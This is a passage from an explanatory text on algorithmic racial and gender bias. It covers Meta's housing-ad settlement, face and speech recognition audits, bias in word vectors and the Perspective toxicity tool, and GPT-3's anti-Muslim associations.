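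The housing results are stronger evidence about race than the job results. Ali and colleagues ran every housing advert twice, swapping the regions that supplied the Black and white voters, so local tastes could not explain the difference. They did not do this for the job adverts, so the racial figures for those could partly reflect regional interest in, say, lumber work. This problem does not affect the figures for men and women. Ali and colleagues also caution that they measured only their own adverts, and that showing an advert to a skewed audience is not necessarily illegal.

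### The settlement with Meta

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over its housing adverts and announced a settlement the same day. Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022) reported that this was the department's first lawsuit to challenge algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The government alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on users' race, sex and other protected attributes. Meta agreed to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and to build a system that would correct skewed delivery. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department said was the maximum under the Act.

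Meta called the new system the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who see a housing advert with the people eligible to see it, and measures the difference as

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

where the sum runs over the groups. Both shares count impressions, meaning each time an advert appears on someone's screen. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% and men receive 600 of 1,000 impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets: variance of at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing adverts, and by estimated race for 81.0%. The 60–40 split in the example would just pass. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026 and for an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse.

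Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the correction works. In Meta's auctions, each advert gets a total value:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. If a housing advert is shown too rarely to women, the system can raise its bid for users when showing them the advert is likely to reduce the gap. The part of the system that changes bids does not receive any individual's sex or race. To measure the gap by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, so the correction depends on the same kind of proxies that can cause discrimination elsewhere.

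Imana and colleagues ran pairs of campaigns that were identical except that only one in each pair used Meta's correction. The correction reduced variance, but Meta passed the cost on to advertisers, whose corrected adverts showed the opportunities to fewer people for the same money.

Imana and colleagues also found that Meta could meet the targets without helping anyone. In the example, it could show the advert again to 200 women who had already seen it. Men and women would then have 600 impressions each and the variance would be zero, but no additional women would have learned of the home. Cutting men's impressions to 400 would also bring the variance to zero. Meta could also concentrate on small advertisers, because an advert with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. The researchers showed that the terms allow these shortcuts, but did not show that Meta intended to use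 them. They also tested an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost advertisers less.

Guidehouse would have trouble detecting such problems because it checks aggregate calculations that Meta sends it without cost information, and it does not run its own test adverts.

Meta has voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit adverts. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) warns that delivery of adverts for other opportunities may still be discriminatory. Imana and colleagues cite research that found skewed delivery of education adverts too.

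Outside tests are less accurate when the testers have to guess users' race. Suppose an advert reaches 30% of Black users and 20% of white users, and a tester builds one audience of each race but guesses wrong for a fifth of the people in both. The advert will reach 28% of the supposedly Black audience and 22% of the supposedly white one, which shrinks the gap from ten percentage points to six. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that such errors can hide a real skew. Platforms also lack some demographic data, and Meta's measure of variance by sex omits impressions shown to users whose sex the company does not know. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examines how to correct skewed delivery when demographic data is missing.

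## Groups missing from the data: faces and voices

A feedback loop can reduce one group's records over time, but many collections of photographs and recordings contain few examples of some groups from the start. A program trained on such a collection can fail badly for those groups and still score well in tests.

Training usually reduces the average error over all the examples. Suppose a face program can learn only one of two rules (the figures are invented). The first gets 1% of group A's faces wrong and 34.7% of group B's. The second gets 4% of both wrong. If group B makes up 5% of the training faces, the first rule has an average error of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 34.7%, or 2.7%, which is below the second rule's 4%, so training would select the first. Training would select the second only if group B's share rose above about 9%. A larger model could learn a separate rule for each group, but it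 would still have few examples from which to learn group B's.

If the test set has the same mix of faces as the training data, the overall score hides the program's low accuracy on group B. The program recognises 99% of group A and 65.3% of group B, and its developer reports an accuracy of 97.3%. The developer also has little reason to work on group B, because raising that group's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points improves the average only as much as raising group A's by half a point.

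Real test sets have had a similar mix. Labeled Faces in the Wild is a collection of celebrity photographs that researchers long treated as the standard test of face recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that it was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One system's developers reported 97.35% accuracy on it but gave no separate figures by race or sex.

A group can also be missing from only part of the data. *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) describes a pornography filter at Clarifai, a New York start-up. The company trained the filter on pornographic images from pornography sites and harmless images from stock-photo services. White people dominated the harmless images but not the pornographic ones, and the filter was learning to identify Black people as pornographic.

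Suppose 300 of 10,000 harmless pictures and 1,500 of 10,000 pornographic ones show Black people (these figures are also invented). Black people appear in 9% of the whole collection, which might seem reasonable, but 83% of the pictures that show them are pornographic. Counting faces in the full collection would not reveal this.

### Google Photos and the gorilla label

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, looked at pictures in Google Photos, a new service that sorted images into folders by what they showed. One folder was called "gorillas". According to Metz, it held more than 80 photographs that Alciné had taken of a Black friend at a concert. Other reports say Alciné was also in the pictures. He posted a screenshot on Twitter.

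Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", as the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported. Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, promised longer-term work on words that need care when applied to people and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces. He also said that image software had trouble with obscured faces, skin tones and lighting, and that Google had once had a problem with tagging people of all races as dogs, according to FOX61's *Google rushes to fix software that tagged African Americans as gorillas* (2015).

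Google never published the exact technical cause. Two former employees who had worked on the technology gave a simpler explanation in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). They said the training images included too few photographs of Black people, and that Google had missed the fault because too few employees tried the feature before its release. Their account is compatible with Zunger's, because poor lighting causes more errors when a program was trained on few similar faces. Nobody outside Google can check either account, and the company did not publish how often the program made such mistakes for Black and for white users.

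The way developers count errors may have contributed. The same app had tagged dogs as horses a month earlier. In a plain average, that mistake counts as much as tagging a Black man as a gorilla, although the second repeats a centuries-old racist insult. A set of correctly labelled animal pictures contains no information about which mistake is worse, so a developer has to add it by giving some errors a higher penalty or forbidding certain labels.

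WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that searches of 40,000 images for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned no results. Google confirmed that it was blocking those labels. Searches for baboons and orangutans still worked. When The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 with 44 images, those searches failed too, so the block seems to have widened. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates, but Apple would not say why.

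The program behind a blocked label may no longer confuse people with apes. The New York Times also gave a picture of a gorilla to Google Lens, a tool that searches the web with photographs. Lens did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas, which suggests it could recognise one. Google said the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, who joined the company after the incident and helped found its Ethical AI group, agreed with removing the label, at least for a time. With billions of users, even a very rare mistake will happen to somebody. The block is a small inconvenience for people who want to find their zoo pictures, but it also prevents users from telling whether Google has fixed the fault.

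### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found in 2016 that a face-detection program did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. One such failure could have many causes. To measure the problem, she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, needed a set of test faces that included enough dark-skinned people of both sexes.

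Existing sets of face photographs included few darker-skinned women. In IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, they made up only 4.4% of the people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified their skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "lighter" and "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

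In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. The table gives the percentage each program got wrong.

| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
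| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

An error rate of 34.7% is very poor on a question with two possible answers, since tossing a coin would get 50% wrong. Looking at sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem, because IBM's program misclassified 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people.

A system's overall error rate depends heavily on who is in the test set. If the photographs had contained the same mix of people as IJB-A, and each group's error rate had stayed the same, IBM's overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12%, and Microsoft's about 2% instead of 6%.

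The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at the South African pictures, which were consistent in quality and included people of many skin types. They checked this because the pictures from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. In the South African pictures, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

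Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones, so dark skin alone does not explain the errors either. Most of its mistakes came from labelling darker-skinned women as male. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes, or certain ways women present themselves. They could not test this, because none of the companies described its training data.

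### What the companies did next

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, two months before making them public. All three companies released new versions by the summer. In August 2018 Buolamwini repeated the test with Deborah Raji, who had worked at Clarifai, and added two companies.

| Program | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
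|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon's and Kairos's software made no errors on lighter-skinned men. According to Metz, Amazon was selling its software to police departments at the time, and Matt Wood, an Amazon executive, objected that the test did not reflect how the service was designed to be used. In June 2020 Amazon announced that it would bar police from using the technology for at least a year.

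Wood had a point about settings, which can change results a great deal. IBM's own test gave an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, against 17% in the outside test. IBM counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence, while Buolamwini and Raji counted every answer. But a customer who needs an answer for every face would get an error rate closer to 17%.

The results suggest, but do not prove, that publicity worked, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Microsoft almost closed the gap within months, so it was not an unavoidable result of photographing dark skin. The companies did not have to sacrifice accuracy for everyone else either, as overall error fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points.

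### Recognising a person

Labelling a face as male or female is different from recognising whose face it is. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that people had widely cited the work on sex classification as evidence about face recognition, which it had not tested. Working for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, they ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots and pictures from visa and immigration applications and border crossings.

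A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. A score at or above a set threshold counts as a match. A false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person, and a false positive is a match between pictures of two different people.

False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among eastern Europeans. Women had more false positives than men. In the US mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people.

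In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of false negatives, so anyone who looked only at that error could have reached the opposite conclusion. Grother and colleagues found that most published work on the subject reported only false negatives.

Some algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, occasionally lower than for white faces. This fits the idea that an algorithm learns to tell apart the kinds of faces most common in its training data. If that data contains few East Asian faces, the algorithm learns less about the details that distinguish them and produces similar lists of numbers for different people. However, Grother and colleagues did not examine the training data, and used the developer's location only as a rough sign of what was in it.

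Several algorithms that search a whole database for one face, including products from Idemia and NEC, had no detectable gap in false positives between demographic groups. Police forces and airports normally use a single algorithm and need to know how it performs on their own pictures, so averages across face recognition algorithms are of little use to them.

### How the threshold changes the gap

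Most systems use the same threshold for everyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that scores for comparisons between two different people from group A follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. In group B the standard deviation is the same but the average is 60, because the algorithm scores people in that group as more alike.

| Threshold | False matches per 100,000 comparisons, group A | False matches per 100,000 comparisons, group B | Ratio |
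|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 135 | 2,275 | 17 |
| 90 | 3 | 135 | 43 |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 prevents more than 2,100 false matches in group B, but the ratio between the groups gets worse. A company citing the difference in false matches and a critic citing the ratio could therefore truthfully disagree about whether the gap had shrunk. The number of false matches matters more than the ratio to people who might be wrongly accused. The higher threshold will also make the system miss more true matches in both groups.

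The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that British police use to search the Police National Database for a suspect's face. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The overall rate for Black people was well over 100 times the rate for white people, a gap as large as the widest in the American test six years earlier.

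The Guardian reported that police chiefs had ordered a higher threshold after learning of the bias, and that this change greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. Those percentages do not measure how many of the lost leads were correct. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

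Some investigations use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, whether or not the suspect is in the database. Every search for someone who is not in it therefore produces false candidates, whatever the person's race, and the outcome depends on the officer who looks through them. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people vary widely in how well they compare faces, and that their accuracy can depend on their own race and sex and on those of the faces.

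A false match on a phone lets a stranger in, which makes phones less secure for people whose faces the system often confuses with others', while a false match on a watch list puts an innocent person under suspicion. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025), Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that barred it from using the technology for security for five years.

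### Transcribing speech

Speech recognition has had a similar gap. Researchers measure it by word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "he was going to his mother's house" and the program writes "he was gone to mother's house", it has changed one word and dropped another, making two errors in seven words, a rate of 0.29.

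In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested speech recognition programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. All five programs had higher word error rates for Black speakers, averaging 0.35 compared with 0.19 for white speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues then compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The gap persisted, so differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain it. They concluded that the programs had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm, probably because the training recordings included too few Black speakers. Region may have played a part, since the white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States.

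An error rate of 0.35 makes a transcript hard to use. Someone who dictates a 200-word message would have about 70 errors to correct, compared with 38 at the white speakers' rate.

### Whether more data is enough

The Gender Shades re-test is the best evidence that adding examples can fix errors caused by having too few. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all described better data as important to improving their programs, but they did not publish what they had added or what else they had changed, so better data may not account for all of the improvement. IBM's program still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women. A program that does well on the test's 1,270 official portraits may also do worse on ordinary snapshots.

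More training examples help less when the picture itself lacks information. Camera makers have often chosen default settings that expose lighter skin better than darker skin, and training cannot restore detail that an underexposed photograph never captured. In the American government test's border-crossing pictures, which officers take quickly and in poor conditions, algorithms more often failed to recognise people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Black people had no such disadvantage in mugshots, for which police use equipment and lighting designed to work for all races. Grother and colleagues recommend better cameras and photographic standards for this kind of error. False positives, however, remained unequal even in the high-quality pictures.

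Clarifai's filter needed a different correction again, which was to add more harmless pictures of Black people. Adding pictures of them from the same pornography sites would have made the filter worse.

Collecting the missing faces can also wrong the people it is meant to help. IBM built its Diversity in Faces collection from Flickr photographs whose owners had never agreed to their use in face recognition. In 2019 Google wanted more dark-skinned faces for a feature on its Android phones, and its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for face scans. The New York Times reported that Google executives called the episode "very disturbing".

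## Prejudice learned from ordinary text: a small classifier, built step by step

A facial analysis program may fail because its developer collected too few pictures of dark-skinned people. The web has plenty of text about every large ethnic group, but people write different things about different groups. A program that learns the meanings of words from this text can also learn the writers' prejudices.

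ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a July 2017 tutorial by Robyn Speer, shows how a program can learn prejudice from ordinary text, and includes all the code. Speer worked on ConceptNet, a database of word meanings for software. In the tutorial, Speer builds a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative, choosing the most typical option at every step. Companies often use such programs to sort customer feedback.

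### From a word list to a score for a name

The program represents each word by a word vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Speer downloaded GloVe, a well-known set of vectors trained on web pages. It has 300 numbers for each of 1.9 million words.

The labels came from a standard list of positive and negative words that two researchers had published in 2004. Speer trained a one-layer classifier on 90% of these words, and it classified 95% of the rest correctly. It scores a word above zero if the word is probably positive and below zero if it is probably negative. For example, "easygoing" scored 8.7 and "totalitarian" scored −10.9, although neither was in the training data. To score a sentence, the program averages the scores of its words.

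| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

Averaging makes the gap between the names look smaller than it is. The sentences about Emily and Shaniqua have four words each and differ only in the last, so the 2.7-point gap between the sentences means that the names are 10.8 points apart, about the same as "world-famous" and "fragile".

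No label in the training data mentioned a name or a nationality. To see where the difference comes from, suppose each word's vector has only two numbers, which record how often the word appears near "wedding" and near "arrest" (the figures are invented).

| Word | Near "wedding" | Near "arrest" | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming | 8 | 1 | Positive | 7 |
| Generous | 7 | 2 | Positive | 5 |
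| Brutal | 1 | 8 | Negative | −7 |
| Corrupt | 2 | 9 | Negative | −7 |
| Emily | 6 | 3 | None | 3 |
| Shaniqua | 3 | 6 | None | −3 |

A one-layer classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Here, a weight of 1 for "wedding" and −1 for "arrest" sorts all four labelled words correctly. The same formula works on any vector, so it also scores the two names. Every label is reasonable, and the prejudice comes from the vectors. In real vectors, the 300 numbers do not stand for particular words, so a developer could not find the pattern by reading them.

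The word list contains no neutral words. When Speer added 800 neutral examples and weighted them heavily, the results hardly changed, so the lack of neutral words doesn't seem to explain why the program gives names a score at all.

### Better vectors and the question of a trade-off

To measure the problem, Speer scored 153 first names typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Muslim people, and calculated an F-statistic, the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. It should be close to 1 if the groups do not differ. Speer then repeated the process with two other sets of vectors.

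| Vectors | F-statistic for names | Accuracy on test words |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, from web pages | 13.0 | 95.0% |
| word2vec, from Google News | 15.6 | 94.3% |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch, adjusted to reduce bias | 3.8 | 97.5% |

With GloVe, a name's group accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores. Training on professional journalism instead of the open web did not reduce the bias. The adjusted vectors greatly reduced the differences between groups but did not remove them. The remaining differences gave an F-statistic of 3.8, which would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

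Speer's figures indicate that a developer can reduce the bias without making the program worse at judging words other than names and nationalities, which the test did not include. This is to be expected, because mentioning Emily does not make a restaurant review more positive, and a program that judged sentiment perfectly would ignore the name. Speer's conclusion that "there is no trade-off" between accuracy and fairness is broader than the figures support. In the Broward County data, the recorded outcomes differed by race, and equalising the false positive rates did involve a trade-off.

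The comparison also does not establish that reducing the bias raised the accuracy. Numberbatch combines GloVe and word2vec with other sources, which could have raised the accuracy on their own. A cleaner test would compare Numberbatch with and without the bias adjustment. Speer was also evaluating ConceptNet's own vectors, with a list of names that the project already used to check them for bias.

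Chris Sweeney (not the Sweeney who studied arrest adverts) and Najafian, two researchers at MIT, later ran a similar test in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*. They used the same word list and the same three families of vectors, but scored words for nationalities and religions instead of names. They measured how unevenly predicted negativity was spread across these words, with zero meaning perfectly even. For nationalities, GloVe scored 0.62, word2vec 0.19 and ConceptNet 0.01. ConceptNet again did best, but GloVe was now worse than word2vec, so Speer's finding that news text did worse than web text may depend on the words tested.

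### Measuring the association directly

Speer's name test builds on research that measured prejudice in the vectors without training a classifier. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), adapted a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words. People tend to pair pleasant words with flowers faster than with insects, and with white Americans' names faster than with Black Americans' names. Caliskan and her co-authors replaced reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

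Let A be a set of pleasant words and B a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

If X is a set of white names and Y a set of Black names, the effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

With sets of equal size, d cannot exceed 2. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the test repeatedly splits the same names into two random groups and counts how often the gap is as large as the real one.

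In GloVe vectors trained on a larger collection of web text, d was 1.41 for names, close to the 1.50 for flowers and insects. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million tries. Caliskan and colleagues also used names from an experiment in which economists answered job adverts with résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with white names received 50% more interview offers. Those names gave a d of 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Caliskan's team suggests that similar associations may help explain the employers' choices, though a match between text and behaviour cannot show that one caused the other.

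Some associations in the vectors describe society accurately. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its workers who were women. Removing such an association could make a program worse at predicting who holds a job, but a program that ranks applicants should not use it.

### Removing a direction

The adjustment in Numberbatch extends a method for reducing gender bias. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son" pointed in roughly the same direction. They combined ten pairs into a single gender direction, g. For every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the part of its vector that lies along g and then restored the vector to its original length:

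new w = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

For example, if the first of two numbers represented gender and "nurse" were (0.6, 0.8), setting the gender number to zero would give (0, 0.8), and rescaling the result to length 1 would give (0, 1). A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two words are equally close to every neutral word, such as "babysit".

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the vectors to generate 150 analogies with "she" and "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each one. At least half the workers called the analogy stereotyped in 19% of cases before the change and 6% after it. "He is to doctor as she is to nurse" became "he is to doctor as she is to physician". Scores on standard tests of vector quality barely changed. The same news vectors also placed "lawyer" and "legislator" near the "whites" end of a line and "butler" and "footballer"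 near the "minorities" end, but the researchers left removing this racial pattern to future work.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that the method mostly hides gender bias. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original vectors and used a program with no information about gender to sort the adjusted versions into two clusters. The clusters matched the original bias of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the adjustment. A classifier trained on 1,000 adjusted words also predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, where guessing would get half right.

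The method clears one direction out of 300, which is like deleting a race column while the other columns still carry the information. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program for sorting résumés could still learn to prefer men from the words that remain clustered together. Their experiments concerned gender and did not include Numberbatch. Numberbatch's drop in F-statistic is a real improvement in one program's scores, but a different program trained on the same vectors might still find the groups.

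### Perspective

Some critics told Speer that nobody doing serious work built software this way. A month later, in ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, Speer published scores from Perspective, a tool that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had launched that year to help websites moderate comments. Perspective estimates how likely people are to find a comment "toxic", meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive others out of a discussion.

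| Comment | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Hello, my name is Emily | 4% |
| Hello, my name is Shaniqua | 21% |
| Let's go get Italian food | 9% |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 29% |
| Christianity is a major world religion | 37% |
| Islam is a major world religion | 66% |

Speer picked these examples by hand, so they show that the fault existed but not how common it was. The post also wrongly stated that Perspective used word2vec. In a correction that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Speer withdrew that claim but maintained that the tool had learned the same biases. Perspective's team denied any inherent bias against non-white names. Others found similar faults. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, tested descriptions of people, and Engadget reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%.

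Jigsaw's researchers offered an explanation for the identity words in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), which examined a related model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since about a tenth of comments were toxic, this implies that more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. This is the same kind of imbalance as in Clarifai's pornography filter, and it can exist even when the labels are correct.

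The explanation works less well for race in that data. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, which implies that only about 11% of comments with the word were toxic, close to the average. The list of 51 identity terms also left out first names. Perspective itself may have learned from more skewed examples, since Google's teaching page *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that most comments in its training data that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic.

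Dixon and colleagues corrected their model by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. They then tested it on 77,000 invented sentences, including harmless ones such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything" and hostile counterparts. Its AUC for telling toxic from harmless comments rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on these sentences and barely changed on ordinary comments (0.960 to 0.959). The choice of examples mattered more than the quantity, since adding the same number of random passages lowered the AUC on the invented sentences to 0.946.

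### When the labels misread a dialect

Adding harmless examples helps when people have labelled the existing ones correctly. For African-American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, the labels may be wrong. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives two sentences that speakers of the dialect understand as equally harmless. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%.

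Sap and his co-authors studied two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for abuse. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and trained a classifier on each collection. The table gives results for the smaller collection, which has 24,783 tweets.

| Measure | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Wrongly marked as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
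| Wrongly marked as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |

A developer who compared only accuracy would think the classifier worked better for African-American English. Even the 46.3% may be too low, because the calculation treats the workers' labels as correct. A harmless tweet that the workers had already marked as offensive does not count as an error.

To find out whether labellers misread the dialect, Sap and colleagues asked new workers to rate 1,351 tweets. In 42.5% of ratings for tweets in African-American English, workers judged that the tweet could offend someone. The share was 33.1% when workers saw a note about the dialect and 30.1% when they saw the author's likely race. The researchers also told both of these groups that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. Some workers may have changed their answers because of this advice or to avoid seeming prejudiced.

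Classifiers can learn this kind of bias without pre-trained word vectors. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets using only counts of words and short phrases. The classifier trained on Davidson's earlier collection marked 17.3% of tweets in Black-aligned language as offensive, compared with 6.5% of tweets in white-aligned language. All five collections produced gaps in the same direction, although one classifier marked white-aligned tweets as racist slightly more often.

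Nobody had labelled the tweets in that comparison, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in how often people wrote something abusive. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues ran another comparison using only tweets that contained the same offensive word. In most cases the gap shrank but did not disappear. The two research groups used some of the same training data, including Davidson's collection, so their results are not fully independent.

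The evidence about Perspective itself is more mixed than the paired sentences suggest. Its scores correlated with African-American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two abuse collections, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. The tool may have scored most everyday tweets in the dialect much like any others, while still giving higher toxicity scores to those that contained particular words.

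### Perspective's later years

Responding to the dialect findings, a Jigsaw representative told Fortune (2019) that "context really matters", but Perspective scored each text without information about who wrote it or to whom. Jigsaw did publish better tests, and *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, a large set of real comments marked for the identities they mention. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* later found that Perspective still scored "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" at 32%, and the same sentence with "French man" at 3%. That comparison changes sex as well as race, so it does not isolate the effect of either.

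Outsiders had trouble tracking whether Perspective improved, because Jigsaw retrained it without announcing every change. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers rescored a well-known collection of text prompts with a newer version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. Jigsaw also never documented who had labelled the training comments, so outsiders could measure the bias against African-American English but not trace its cause. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published a lot about them, and that closed competitors may be no better.

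At its peak the tool handled 500 million requests a day, for customers including *The New York Times*. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so researchers can keep studying it.

Perspective's mistakes may outlast it, because developers also used it to filter chatbots' training text. Google and DeepMind, among others, scored their training text with Perspective and removed what it flagged. A filter that mistakes a dialect for abuse removes harmless writing by people who use that dialect, so a model trained on the remaining text has fewer examples of how they write.

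## Large language models: open prejudice, hidden prejudice and clean-looking training data

A large language model learns to predict how a text continues, and it writes by repeatedly adding a likely next word. Speer's sentiment program could only give a name a score, because it worked from word vectors. A language model can turn similar associations into a story, a salary estimate or a hiring decision.

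### GPT-3 and Muslims

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from more than 570 gigabytes of text, too much for anyone to read and check. Most of it came from the web. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the model the opening words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of its continuations were violent. When they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians", about 15% were violent. The weapons and settings varied from story to story, so the model was not just repeating a few headlines.

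In another test, the model had to complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to". It answered "terrorist" 23% of the time. When "Jewish" replaced "Muslim", it answered "money" 5% of the time.

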